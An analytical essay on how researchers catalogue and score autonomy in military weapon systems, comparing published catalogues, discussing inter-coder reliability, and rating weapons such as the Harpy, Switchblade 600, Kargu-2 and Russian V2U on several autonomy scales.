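Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, reports that delegates to the UN talks usually mentioned only two or three weapons in service, such as the Harpy and an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The ICRC asked for more data, and Heather Roff responded with one of the first catalogues, a database of 284 weapon systems. SIPRI published a larger study of 381 military systems in 2017. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, covered only 24 loitering munitions but described each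 at length.

### Which weapons the researchers included

| Catalogue | Systems | How the researchers chose them | How they recorded autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff | 284 | Deployed weapons from the main manufacturers in five large arms-exporting countries | About 20 variables, nearly all yes or no |
| Boulanin and Verbruggen | 381 | Weapons and unarmed military robots, deployed or in development, from 12 large arms-producing countries | Functions in five areas, including mobility and targeting |
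| Watts and Bode | 24 | A worldwide sample of loitering munitions | Written descriptions |

Roff's five countries were the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany. The selection rule therefore left out Israel's Harpy, one of the few weapons the diplomats had been discussing. Roff and Moyes (2017) explain in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* that the manufacturers came from SIPRI's list of the 100 largest arms companies. That list excluded Chinese companies because SIPRI lacked their sales figures, so Roff must have chosen them in some other way.

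Of the 381 systems in SIPRI's dataset, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and the status of 11 was unclear. Manufacturers had finished developing 225 of the 381, but armed forces were not necessarily using all of these. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted development as complete even if nobody had bought the system or its users had retired it. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, appears in their tables as a completed weapon with no users.

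Leaving out guided munitions affected the results as well as the workload. Before launching a Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile, the crew can give it an area to search and a type of target, such as armoured vehicles. The missile then finds and attacks a match without further human approval. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that it works very much like a loitering weapon, and they include it in a separate table of guided munitions that they call non-representative. One of their main findings is that loitering weapons are the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets autonomously, but by their own description the Brimstone does this too.

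They also required loitering weapons to stay in the air for more than 30 minutes, which excluded the American Switchblade, which can fly for ten. The table still includes two cancelled American weapons that could fly for exactly 30 minutes. Watts and Bode set no such limit and list two versions of the Switchblade. Part of the increase in small loitering munitions from the earlier catalogue to the later one therefore comes from this rule rather than from growth in the number of such weapons.

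### How they turned functions into variables

Roff's dataset had 256 systems and 15 key variables at the stage that Roff and Moyes describe. All the variables were yes or no except fire control, which ran from 0 to 4. Roff combined most of them into three indices:

- Self-mobility covers moving, navigating, homing in on a target and persistence.
- Self-direction covers identifying targets, telling them apart in images, ranking them and acquiring them.
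- Self-determination covers the decision to engage, sharing information automatically, setting goals, changing goals and learning.

Each index is a weighted sum, rescaled so that the highest possible score is 1. Homing belongs under mobility because Roff defined it, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, as a weapon's ability to steer itself to follow a target that has already been identified. A missile that follows a ship its operators chose therefore gets credit for homing but not for choosing the ship.

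The decision to engage is the most important variable for telling whether a weapon can attack without a person, but it is combined in one index with variables such as planning and learning. If the five variables in that index have equal weights, an automatic gun that decides when to fire but does nothing else on the list scores 0.2. A drone that shares data automatically and plans its own mission, but asks permission before each attack, scores 0.4. Anyone looking for weapons that attack by themselves would have to check the engagement variable instead of the index.

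Yes-or-no coding also needs a rule for missing evidence. If a coder enters 0 because no public source mentions target ranking, readers can't tell whether the weapon cannot rank targets or nobody has written about it. SIPRI avoids this problem with a category for unclear cases, and Watts and Bode avoid it by writing "No Data Available" where they found nothing.

Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded functions in five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines or troops) and health management (such as refuelling and detecting faults). A system counted under targeting if it performed any step from identifying a target to engaging it. This put a surveillance drone that points out ships to an analyst in the same group as a gun that fires by itself, so they then divided the group by the role humans played.

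### What the researchers found

Roff found that most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, and that few if any had self-determination. A weapon can engage targets by itself and still score low on self-determination, so the finding does not mean that few weapons could do this. Conn reports that Roff saw developers concentrating on communications, target identification and learning, and expected newer systems to receive vaguer tasks.

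Mobility was the most common autonomous function in SIPRI's dataset. Boulanin and Verbruggen found it in 277 of the 336 systems that could move, or 82 per cent. Three things limit what this figure can say about weapons:

- They included a system only if it had an autonomous function in at least one of the five areas, so a high share is partly a result of the selection.
- Of the 277 systems, 184 were unarmed and only 83 were known to be armed.
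- Most of the systems with autonomous navigation followed a series of coordinates that a person had entered, which the researchers thought was arguably not true autonomy.

The results for targeting are more useful. Boulanin and Verbruggen found some autonomy in targeting in 154 systems:

| What the software does | Systems |
|---|---|
| Helps a person decide, and the person keeps the decision to engage | 50 |
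| Can engage targets without direct human involvement | 49 |
| Helps a person decide, but may also be able to engage alone | 31 |
| Finds or classifies targets for others, on a system not known to be armed | 24 |

The first three groups add up to 130 armed systems. Of these, 49 could engage alone and another 31 were unclear, so the share that could engage alone was between 38 per cent (49 systems) and 62 per cent (80 systems). Most of the unclear systems were air defence systems.

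Even the count of 49 systems that can engage alone is slightly uncertain, because the sentence reporting it has a footnote that would contradict it. According to the footnote, open sources did not show whether the recognition software was connected to automatic fire control. The footnote fits the 31 unclear systems much better and was probably misplaced.

Most of the 49 systems protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. People generally supervise them, and the automatic mode is for attacks too fast for a person to respond to. Offensive weapons are much rarer. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified only four operational loitering weapons that could find, track and attack targets on their own after launch: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, all Israeli. Developers cancelled five others in the same table before they entered service, partly because of unease about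 autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

Counts of countries with such weapons vary even more with the definition. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can engage targets autonomously under human supervision. Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defence systems in at least 89. The technology is unlikely to have spread that far in two years, so a broader definition probably explains most of the difference. Their SIPRI map also covers "semi-automatic" systems, and the oldest system they counted as still in use was a Soviet missile from 1957.

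### The limits of open sources

SIPRI's researchers used industry guides, company websites, news reports, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. Their printed tables use stars to show how reliable this information is, where the dataset uses colours. One star means the sources conflict, two stars mean there were too few sources, and no star means the information is reasonably trustworthy. The table of active protection systems, which defend vehicles by intercepting or misdirecting incoming missiles, lists 17 systems, of which two have one star and a third has two stars.

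The stars appear beside the weapon's name, so they grade the whole entry, but the evidence for a weapon can be good for some functions and poor for others. For example, a video may show that a drone takes off by itself, while no public source shows whether it needs permission to attack. A coder who wanted to exclude weak evidence about engagement would need a separate grade for that function.

The entry by Watts and Bode for the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese loitering munition that attacks radars, is uneven in the same way. They found no data on its weight and marked the field accordingly. Their information on human control is mostly inference. They write that the munition can "possibly" attack matching radar signals without direct supervision, as similar weapons such as the Harpy can. A table of yes-or-no variables would still show a gap for the missing weight, but it would hide the doubt about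 human control by recording that statement as a 1 or a 0.

Watts and Bode give three warnings about their catalogue. They had neither used the munitions nor watched anyone test them, so their entries are indicative. Sources use "autonomy" in vague and sometimes contradictory ways. And they did not know the rules under which armed forces operate the munitions. The munitions may have automated features that nobody uses, and Watts and Bode write that they "cannot claim to know whether these capabilities have been fielded". Their catalogue is therefore mainly evidence of technical capability, and much weaker evidence of authorised mode or observed use.

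Manufacturers' claims can also bias the coding in either direction. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a study of ten systems for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, found that some companies advertise autonomy as a sign of innovation, while others emphasise that people still make the decisions. The Australian Drone 40, a small loitering munition that an infantry grenade launcher can fire, reportedly recognises the radar profile of certain tanks. Its manufacturer's chief executive has said it will never attack without human confirmation. A coder could record the recognition as a capability, but would need evidence from the software or from the armies that bought the drone to confirm the chief executive's claim.

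Campaigners for strict rules on these weapons have no better access. Stop Killer Robots acknowledges that it is hard to verify how much autonomy a system has over which function. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) names several manufacturers of autonomous weapons but notes that independently verified accounts of the weapons' use are limited.

### The Harpy in two catalogues

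The Harpy should be an easy case, because it is old and well known. Both SIPRI and Watts and Bode included it:

| | Boulanin and Verbruggen | Watts and Bode |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the air | 120 minutes | 9 hours |
| Users | 6 | 5 countries, listed by name |
| Harpy NG, a later version | Separate entry, with 540 minutes | Variant within the Harpy entry |
| Human role after launch | None | None needed, though a later upgrade added a data link for choosing targets remotely |

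Both catalogues record that the Harpy can select and engage a target on its own, but Watts and Bode list a search time of nine hours and SIPRI lists two. SIPRI gives the nine-hour figure for a newer version, the Harpy NG. Watts and Bode cite the manufacturer's website, which may describe the newer version under the old name. If so, both figures are right, and the catalogues differ on whether the two versions count as one weapon.

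A scale of discretion based on search time would rank the Harpy in one catalogue well above the Harpy in the other. A Harpy with the data link could also let an operator choose the target, while an older one could not, so a coder who writes only "Harpy" has mixed two weapons that give the operator different roles.

The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative, poses a similar problem. Kayser gives it its own entry and reports both human approval through a video link and a "fully autonomous" mode, but says it is unclear what the second involves. Watts and Bode treat it as another variant of the Harpy and cite a report that it can attack transmitting radars by itself, while an operator guides it by camera against targets that give off no signal. A coder with Watts and Bode's description could score the two kinds of attack separately, but one with only Kayser's would have to guess when each mode applies.

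Combining two catalogues can produce errors that neither contains. Watts and Bode list the Orbiter 1K under anti-personnel weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen list it as capable of autonomous engagement but think this mode is only for attacking air defences. Someone who merged the two tables could conclude that the Orbiter 1K attacks people autonomously, which neither source says.

Sources can also disagree about what a label for the human role means. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K also have a "human-in-the-loop" mode, in which an operator supervises the weapon and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Under the Human Rights Watch definitions they reprint, a person who can only abort is on the loop, but they don't say whether the weapon also needs a command to attack. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop in this mode in April 2016,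 when it hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh. The Harop counts in the dataset as a weapon with autonomous engagement, although an operator was involved in its best-documented attacks in Nagorno-Karabakh.

Catalogues that agree may not have reached their findings independently. Watts and Bode used earlier catalogues among their sources, and everyone who writes about the Harpy is likely to use information from the same manufacturer.

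### Whether a second coder would agree

None of the three catalogues appears to report Cohen's kappa or any other measure of inter-coder agreement. Roff may have been the only coder of her catalogue, since she told Conn "I code them", and in that case there was no agreement to measure. Two colleagues helped Watts and Bode research the Chinese and Russian munitions, so an apparent difference between Chinese and Israeli weapons could come partly from who researched them.

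Kappa would be especially useful for yes-or-no variables, where agreement by chance can make simple percentages misleading. Suppose two coders examine the same 100 weapons and disagree about six of them on each of two variables:

| Invented variable | Both say yes | Only the first says yes | Only the second says yes | Both say no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigates alone | 47 | 3 | 3 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 |
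| Learns after deployment | 2 | 3 | 3 | 92 | 94% | 0.37 |

For navigation, each coder says yes to half the weapons, so they would agree on 50 per cent by chance (0.5² + 0.5²). Kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.88. For learning, each coder says yes to only five weapons. If they chose those five at random, they would still agree on 90.5 per cent of the weapons, nearly always because both said no (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Both coders said yes to only two of the eight weapons that at least one of them marked as learning.

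Researchers should therefore report kappa for each function separately. Pooling the two variables in the example would give a kappa of about 0.85, which looks good, and readers would miss the problem with learning. In a real catalogue, easy variables such as mobility could make the whole dataset look reliable even if coders often disagreed about who decides to engage. "Unclear" should be its own category in the calculation, because one coder may write it where another writes "no".

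Such a test would take little work, because SIPRI's researchers had already collected several sources for many weapons. Two people could code 50 of those files independently. A high kappa would show that the coding rules were clear, but not that the scores were correct. Two coders who both relied on the manufacturer's website for the Harpy would both record nine hours, whichever version of the weapon the website described.

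### Newer lists and a proposal to code capabilities

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists examples of AI-enabled lethal autonomous weapons that are deployed or in development. Advocacy groups also track such weapons. The Future of Life Institute runs a database called Autonomous Weapons Watch, and Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* describes a team, created in 2021, that follows existing and announced weapons. Watts and Bode invited readers to send corrections to their *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), but its download page has only that first version.

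The 2025 list includes weapons that meet the paper's own definition, and the campaign's monitors choose systems with features that might inform the debate. Both methods are good for finding examples, but a list of autonomous weapons cannot show what share of all weapons is autonomous, because it leaves out the rest. SIPRI's dataset was also selective, but it included 50 weapons whose operators kept the decision to engage, which allowed a comparison.

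Conn, who had reported on Roff's database in 2016, later helped to propose a different kind of catalogue. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) made the proposal in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, which they wrote for an international commission on military AI that the Dutch government had set up. They argue that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon, because people usually classify weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose, and designers can add autonomous capabilities to virtually any of them. Some of these capabilities, such as planning a robot's path, worry hardly anyone, while others, such as recognising the faces of human targets, are deeply controversial.

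They therefore want to catalogue the capabilities in a public database, which would describe each one under four headings: what it is, what people might use it for, how programmers build it, and its known risks. The developer of each military system would also keep a more detailed file with 11 headings. These would add the system's components, the people or networks it depends on, and what could go wrong at each stage from design to deployment.

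Their worked example is facial recognition. A weapon could use it to confirm that a person in front of it is a particular target, to search for that person in a public place, or to attack everyone with a certain characteristic, such as wearing glasses. A single yes-or-no variable would score all three uses the same, although the third leaves much more of the choice of target to the weapon than the first does. Coding these uses separately would therefore improve any function profile.

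Conn and colleagues also want developers to record how capabilities interact, which a list of separate scores leaves out. A fixed gun with facial recognition can identify only people who walk past, while a drone that navigates well could use the same software to pursue someone across a city. Both weapons would score 1 for recognition, and a coder would see the difference only by reading that score together with the navigation entry.

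The proposal has a serious gap as a measuring instrument because its public database would describe capabilities without listing which weapons have them. That information would be in the developers' files, most of which Conn and colleagues expect to remain confidential. The four public headings have no ranks, and none covers whether a person must approve an attack. The proposal does not code any actual weapon, so nobody has yet tested whether two people would fill in the headings the same way. The proposal could still give outside researchers a shared list of clearly described functions, but they would have to find out for themselves which weapons perform them.

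## The same weapons scored on each scale

The catalogues record what weapons do, but they do not place them on the Sheridan–Verplank or NATO scales. Scoring a few familiar weapons on each scale shows where careful coders would disagree, and why. Six weapons cover most of the difficulties:

- the Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that defends warships
- the Harpy, the Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars
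- the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition that can destroy armoured vehicles
- the Altius 600 and 700, two drones from the American company Anduril
- the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram Turkish quadcopter with a warhead
- the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that first appeared in combat in February 2025

### Scoring rules and results

The scores below are the author's own. They count human involvement from launch or activation. They use the condensed Sheridan–Verplank list, but merge levels 7 to 10 into "7+" because outsiders can rarely tell those levels apart. The list describes decisions, so each function needs its own reading of it:

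- Navigation is at 1 if a person steers, 6 if the weapon steers itself but a person can redirect it, and 7+ if nobody can.
- Target selection is at 1 if a person finds and chooses the target without help, and 2 to 4 if software offers candidates and a person chooses. It is at 5 if software proposes a target and a person must approve it, 6 if a person can only veto it, and 7+ if nobody can.
- Engagement is at 5 if the weapon needs a person's command to attack a particular target, 6 if a person can only veto the attack, and 7+ if nobody can. A command at launch counts if the person had already chosen the target.

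The NATO column uses the 2004 industrial advisory group's scale, which runs from 1 (behaviour depends on the operator's input) to 4 (software can change its own rules). A range means that the evidence or the scale's wording allows more than one score.

| Weapon and mode | Navigation | Target selection | Engagement | NATO level | Directive 3000.09 category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, approval mode | None | 2–5 | 5 | 1–3 | Semi-autonomous |
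| Phalanx, automatic mode | None | 6–7+ | 6–7+ | 2–3 | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Harpy, without a data link | 7+ | 7+ | 7+ | 2–3 | Other autonomous |
| Switchblade 600 | 1, then 6–7+ in the final dive | 1–4 | 5 | 1–3 | Semi-autonomous |
| Altius, as operators reportedly use it | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1–3 | Semi-autonomous |
| Altius, as Anduril has marketed it | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | Operator-supervised autonomous |
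| Kargu-2, as its maker now describes it | 6 | 1–5 | 5 | 1–4 | Semi-autonomous |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, if it had no data link | 7+ | 1–4 or 7+ | 5 or 7+ | 2–4 | Semi-autonomous or other autonomous |
| V2U, manual mode | 1 | 1–4 | 5 | 1 | Not covered, or semi-autonomous |
| V2U, AI targeting as Ukraine describes it | 6–7+ | 6–7+ | 6–7+ | 3–4 | Operator-supervised or other autonomous |

### The Phalanx and its switch

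The Phalanx has no navigation of its own because the ship carries it. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it selects targets by checking whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. It engages only objects with speeds between two limits that the crew can adjust. If several objects qualify, guns of this type generally attack the most imminent threat first.

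Air defence systems have two engagement modes. In one, an operator must approve every launch and can intervene at one or more earlier points. In the other, automatic mode, the system fires by itself at anything that meets its criteria, while an operator watches and can abort. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that guns like the Phalanx normally run in automatic mode, because they are a ship's last defence, but they found too little information to compare navies' rules.

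Switching from approval to automatic mode moves engagement from level 5 to at least level 6 and changes the directive category, even though the gun and its software stay the same. Coders can avoid disagreeing about the scores by giving each mode its own row.

The range of 6 to 7+ in automatic mode is harder to narrow, because it depends on whether the crew has enough time for a real veto. The Rapier, a British air defence missile, launches six seconds after detecting a target. ARI, an American group that wants Congress to regulate autonomous weapons, proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision, though it would exempt time-critical defensive systems. If a coder required five seconds for level 6, a Rapier in automatic mode would pass only if its operator noticed the target within a second of detection.

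The directive category depends less on those seconds. Operators must be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but not necessarily before it fires its first shot. A sailor who is too late to prevent the first burst may still be able to switch the gun off before the second. Coders should therefore agree on the directive category more often than on the Sheridan–Verplank level.

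The NATO range has a different cause, and watching the gun for longer would not narrow it. One coder could describe the three tests as fixed, preprogrammed functions, which is level 2. Another could say that the gun pursues the goal of protecting the ship by following fixed rules, which is level 3.

### The Harpy's simple rules

All three of the Harpy's functions score 7+, because no operator takes part in the attack after launch. According to Watts and Bode, it can abandon an attack by itself and resume its patrol if the radar switches off. Since nobody supervises it, it counts as "other autonomous" under the directive, and such weapons nearly always need senior approval.

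Yet the software only compares signals with a list. ARI distinguishes older autonomous weapons, which follow rules that engineers can trace, from systems that learn their rules from data and can fail unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. The Harpy's list-matching is of the older type, so the Harpy scores only 2 or 3 on the NATO scale. Like a landmine, it ranks higher on scales that measure the human role than on scales that measure sophistication.

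Under the directive, operators do not select targets by loading the library, since a type of radar is not a specific target group. Even careful researchers can treat stored profiles inconsistently. Watts and Bode discuss reports that operators of the KUB, a Russian loitering munition, can load images of a vehicle type for the weapon to search for, and they conclude that this is consistent with a human in the loop. The Harpy also searches for a profile that its operators loaded, yet their entry on it describes attacks without immediate human supervision. If the KUB works as reported, the same coding rule should apply to both weapons.

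### A required command and an optional one

Of the six weapons, the Switchblade 600 has some of the clearest evidence on engagement. Its operator flies it from a portable control station for up to 40 minutes. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, told buyers that a person must confirm the target in an arming sequence before it strikes. The operator can also call off an attack and choose another target. The operator's abilities to approve and abort a strike both point to level 5 for engagement and the semi-autonomous category.

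Target selection has a range of 1 to 4 because analysts report that the Switchblade has automatic target recognition, but public sources do not show what the operator sees. The software might highlight every vehicle, suggest one, or only help the camera hold a target the operator has chosen. A person chooses the target in each case, so the uncertainty does not affect the directive category.

Just Security reports that people largely piloted earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive, when the weapon could keep pursuing its target even if it lost the data link. The navigation score rises from 1 to either 6 or 7+ in the final dive, depending on whether the operator can still redirect the weapon. The engagement score stays at 5 because a person had already ordered an attack on that target.

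The Altius can reportedly do much more by itself. Anduril's Lattice software lets several of the drones recognise and track targets and coordinate a hunt, and the company describes one operator commanding teams of them. For target selection and engagement, Anduril's on-the-loop marketing suggests level 6, but its chief executive's account of operators approving each attack suggests level 5.

This disagreement comes from the difference between what a weapon can technically do and the mode in which it is authorised to operate. Just Security resolves it by reading the directive to mean that a weapon is fully autonomous if it is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets alone. On that reading, the Altius is semi-autonomous, although the directive's wording would also allow it to be classed as autonomous.

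According to Just Security, both system design and operating procedure prevent the Altius from attacking without approval. Removing a restriction built into the software would take new software, but a commander could lift a purely procedural one with an order. Both cases get a 5 in the table, so a catalogue should record separately whether software or a rule enforces the approval.

### The Kargu-2 before and after Libya

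STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2, has changed its description of the drone. According to Watts and Bode, STM appears to have advertised both "autonomous and manual modes" before March 2021, when the UN panel published its report on Libya. A 2018 promotional video shows the drone detecting and attacking a parked pickup truck, and calls the drone "fire-and-forget" once someone has entered the target's coordinates.

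After the UN report, STM emphasised human control. In June 2021 its chief executive said that the drone could not make fully autonomous attacks. He said its AI was mostly for navigation, and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. In a press release the next month, STM said that the drone was autonomous only in navigation. It still advertised automatic target recognition, but Watts and Bode found no technical documentation of how it works.

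A coder who used the 2018 video could give the Kargu-2 a much higher score than one who used the 2021 press release. The drone may have changed in between, but the change in advertising does not show that it did. STM had a commercial reason to stress autonomy before the report and a reputational reason to deny it afterwards, so neither description is good evidence on its own.

Even the 2018 video leaves unclear whether a person or the drone selects the target. "Fire-and-forget" could describe a drone that flies to coordinates a person chose and explodes there, or one that flies to the same coordinates and then looks for a truck, possibly choosing among several.

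The same ambiguity affects the UN panel's account of Libya, which Watts and Bode read as suggesting only that the Kargu-2 "may have" attacked without immediate human supervision. Suppose the drones did attack without a data link. They would score 1 to 4 on target selection and count as semi-autonomous if operators had chosen particular vehicles before launch, but 7+ and autonomous if the drones found the vehicles themselves. A midpoint score would fit neither account.

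The Kargu-2 could also receive any level on the NATO scale. Someone who relies on STM's statement about complete human control would choose level 1. But STM once advertised deep-learning algorithms, so someone who counts training before delivery as learning could choose level 4.

### What Ukraine published about the V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence agency released its findings on the V2U on 9 June 2025, after examining captured drones. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's description of the V2U's key feature as "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The wording on the agency's sanctions website was more cautious. According to SMG Conferences, the site listed object detection and recognition, followed by "automatic targeting possible". A coder could enter 7+ for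 target selection based on the first statement, but should probably enter "unclear" based on the second.

The physical evidence is stronger for navigation. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a good camera, a downward-facing laser sensor and a 128-gigabyte drive. Ukrainian intelligence suggested that the drone compares its camera footage with terrain images on the drive. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* also only presumes this. It adds that the drone has only one satellite-navigation module, which probably means its designers expected jamming.

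Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* likewise finds the navigation easier to assess than the targeting. The drone's Nvidia Jetson computer is powerful enough to run recognition software, but Calibre Defence did not know what the developers had trained the drone to attack. Calibre Defence thought it would recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers fairly easily, but would have much more trouble with the civilian cars that soldiers often use near the front, unless its camera captured uniformed soldiers getting in.

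The V2U also has a manual mode, in which an operator watches its camera feed and steers it over the mobile phone network through a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. A person then controls the whole attack, so the drone may fall outside the directive, which does not cover munitions that an operator steers by hand. Like the Phalanx, the V2U needs a separate row for each mode, but an observer of a V2U strike usually cannot tell which mode the Russians used.

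In May 2025, seven V2Us circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at parked vehicles and people in a market, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us. He said the drones had apparently detected and selected these targets themselves. Each had coloured markings on its wings, which he thought helped the drones recognise one another. The markings are some evidence that software kept the formation together, but they do not show who or what chose the market, and an operator watching live video could have done so. Long War Journal therefore states its conclusions about the drone's AI only on the condition that the drones identified the targets themselves.

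### One drone, two descriptions

The 2026 CSIS paper on defining autonomy describes the V2U in two ways that could produce very different scores. Someone who copied "fully autonomous" into a database would put the drone at the top of the scale, but the paper also denies that anyone has fielded end-to-end autonomy, which would leave the top rank empty.

The statements are compatible if end-to-end autonomy requires more functions than full autonomy does. The evidence for the V2U varies across the functions that CSIS lists for end-to-end autonomy:

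- No public source shows that it plans its own route.
- Its components suggest that it can navigate without GPS.
- Ukrainian intelligence says that it can search for and select targets.
- Its dive can be nearly vertical, but it is not known whether the software chooses the angle.

The drone could therefore meet the ICRC's test, which covers only selecting and attacking targets, without being autonomous from end to end. But the CSIS paper does not define "fully autonomous" this narrowly, so a coder has to supply the explanation.

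### Wreckage without an antenna

More recent wreckage provides better evidence about a different Russian drone, the Molniya. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on an attack that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras and Jetson computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted radio signals. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and its code for recognising targets.

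The drone had no antenna, so nobody could approve or veto anything after launch. This rules out manual control, which remains a possible explanation for V2U strikes. The code is also better evidence of target selection than a powerful computer, which could be there only for navigation. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, so outsiders have to rely on the Ukrainian officials' account of the one that killed the civilians.

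Coders could still disagree about what the Molniya selected. Investigators believe that an operator programs it to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and that it then picks out an object there, such as a propane tank. If the target is the petrol station, a person selected it and the drone chose only where to hit it, so the directive would probably classify the drone as semi-autonomous. The drone is autonomous if the target is the tank, which it selected itself. Meduza called it "fully autonomous" in a headline, which depends on treating the tank as the target.

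The same question applies to the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly strike particular weak points on a vehicle. CSIS (2026) attributes this ability to better-trained recognition software. Choosing a weak point on a tank that an operator has already picked seems more like aiming than target selection. But the size of the object matters, because a larger one, such as a petrol station, may contain people and vehicles metres from the aim point.

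The Russian company Kronshtadt had promoted its large Orion drone as becoming gradually more autonomous. CSIS reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage of Orions did not find the advanced onboard computers that AI processing typically needs. CSIS concluded that the Orion was essentially a piloted aircraft with some automated assistance.

A missing part is generally more informative than one that is present. A drone without an antenna cannot wait for approval by radio, and one without a suitable computer cannot run demanding recognition software on board. But a drone with an antenna may not have used it, and a powerful computer may do several jobs. Even a missing computer is limited evidence, because software on the ground could select targets for the drone.

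### Operation Spiderweb

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 quadcopter attack on Russian airfields, is hard to score because control could pass between pilot and software within one attack. According to Just Security, operators chose the target groups, but the drones could rank targets and keep flying without a radio signal.

What happened before the signal failed would determine the score. Three sequences are possible:

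- The pilot chooses one aircraft, the signal fails, and the software completes the flight. A person selected the target, so target selection is at 1 to 4 and engagement is at 5.
- The pilot chooses a row of parked aircraft, the signal fails, and the software picks one. The directive still treats this as semi-autonomous, because the pilot selected a specific group. On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, the choice of the individual aircraft is at 7+.
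- The signal fails before the pilot chooses anything, and the software searches for an aircraft. Target selection and engagement are both at 7+, and the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon.

Just Security's account fits the second sequence best and the first fairly well. It gives no reason to think the third occurred, although a drone with this software might have been capable of it. Without a record of when each drone lost contact, a coder cannot determine how many attacks followed each sequence.

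Navigation is easier to score. Its score was 1 while a pilot steered the drone and 7+ after the signal failed, so a scorer could record both values and the time of the change. An average would not describe any part of the flight. Target selection needs only one score, for the moment when the drone committed to its target, but the scorer has to know whether "the target" means the row of aircraft or a single aircraft in it.

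Just Security also mentions that the drones could detonate autonomously on impact. This should not raise the engagement score, because an ordinary artillery shell with a contact fuse does the same. The person or software that committed the drone to the attack had already decided to use force.

A drone's type is a poor guide to its score in such cases. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian companies are developing standalone software for recognition, navigation and the final approach, for use on many platforms. Two quadcopters of the same model could therefore have different function profiles, so a coder would need to know which software each one carried.

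### What ALFUS would need

The table has no column for ALFUS, the American framework that scores the mission and the surroundings as well as human independence. Public sources do not contain enough information to complete a score for any of the six weapons. The most important gaps differ from one weapon to another:

- Phalanx: how well it copes with decoys and with civilian aircraft nearby, and how much work it leaves for the crew.
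- Harpy: the contents of its signal library, and how reliably it separates similar radars.
- Switchblade 600: how much of a typical flight the operator spends steering.
- Altius: how many drones one operator controls, and how often they ask for a decision.
- Kargu-2: what its recognition software can do, and which parts of it operators use.
- V2U: the images in its training data, and its error rates in fields, forests and towns.

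Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that automatic target recognition deteriorated rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. A weapon that identifies tanks in an open field may therefore fail in a town. The finding indicates the direction of the effect but not its size, and software has changed since then, so an ALFUS coder would need test results for the particular weapon.

### Which functions coders can score consistently

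Navigation is the easiest function to score. Apart from the Phalanx, which does not navigate, six of the eight rows in the table have a single navigation level. Scores differ mainly over routes that a person entered before launch, and counting only what happens after launch removes that disagreement. Cameras, map images and satellite receivers also provide physical evidence of how a weapon navigates. This evidence may support only an inference, as with the V2U, but several sources drew the same inference about that weapon.

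Engagement scores are nearly as consistent if the coder knows which mode the weapon was in. Seven of the ten rows have a single level, and coders should usually agree on whether a manual describes approval, a veto or neither. They are much less likely to agree about a particular strike, because the V2U and perhaps the Kargu-2 can attack in more than one way. For those attacks, "unclear" is a better entry than a guess based on the brochure.

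Target selection is the least consistent of the three, with a single level in only three rows. More evidence would narrow some of the ranges, for example by showing what a Switchblade operator sees on the screen. But it would not settle whether a stored profile counts as a human choice, or whether the target is a petrol station or a tank inside it. Those questions depend on the definition, so two coders with complete access to the weapon could still disagree.

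In seven rows, the directive category is also the same across the available evidence, because it ignores many of the finer differences between levels. It fails where coders most need it, in attacks by weapons that may or may not have chosen their own targets. The NATO level is the least useful because eight of the ten rows have a range, mostly because its wording does not separate the software's abilities from the operator's authority.

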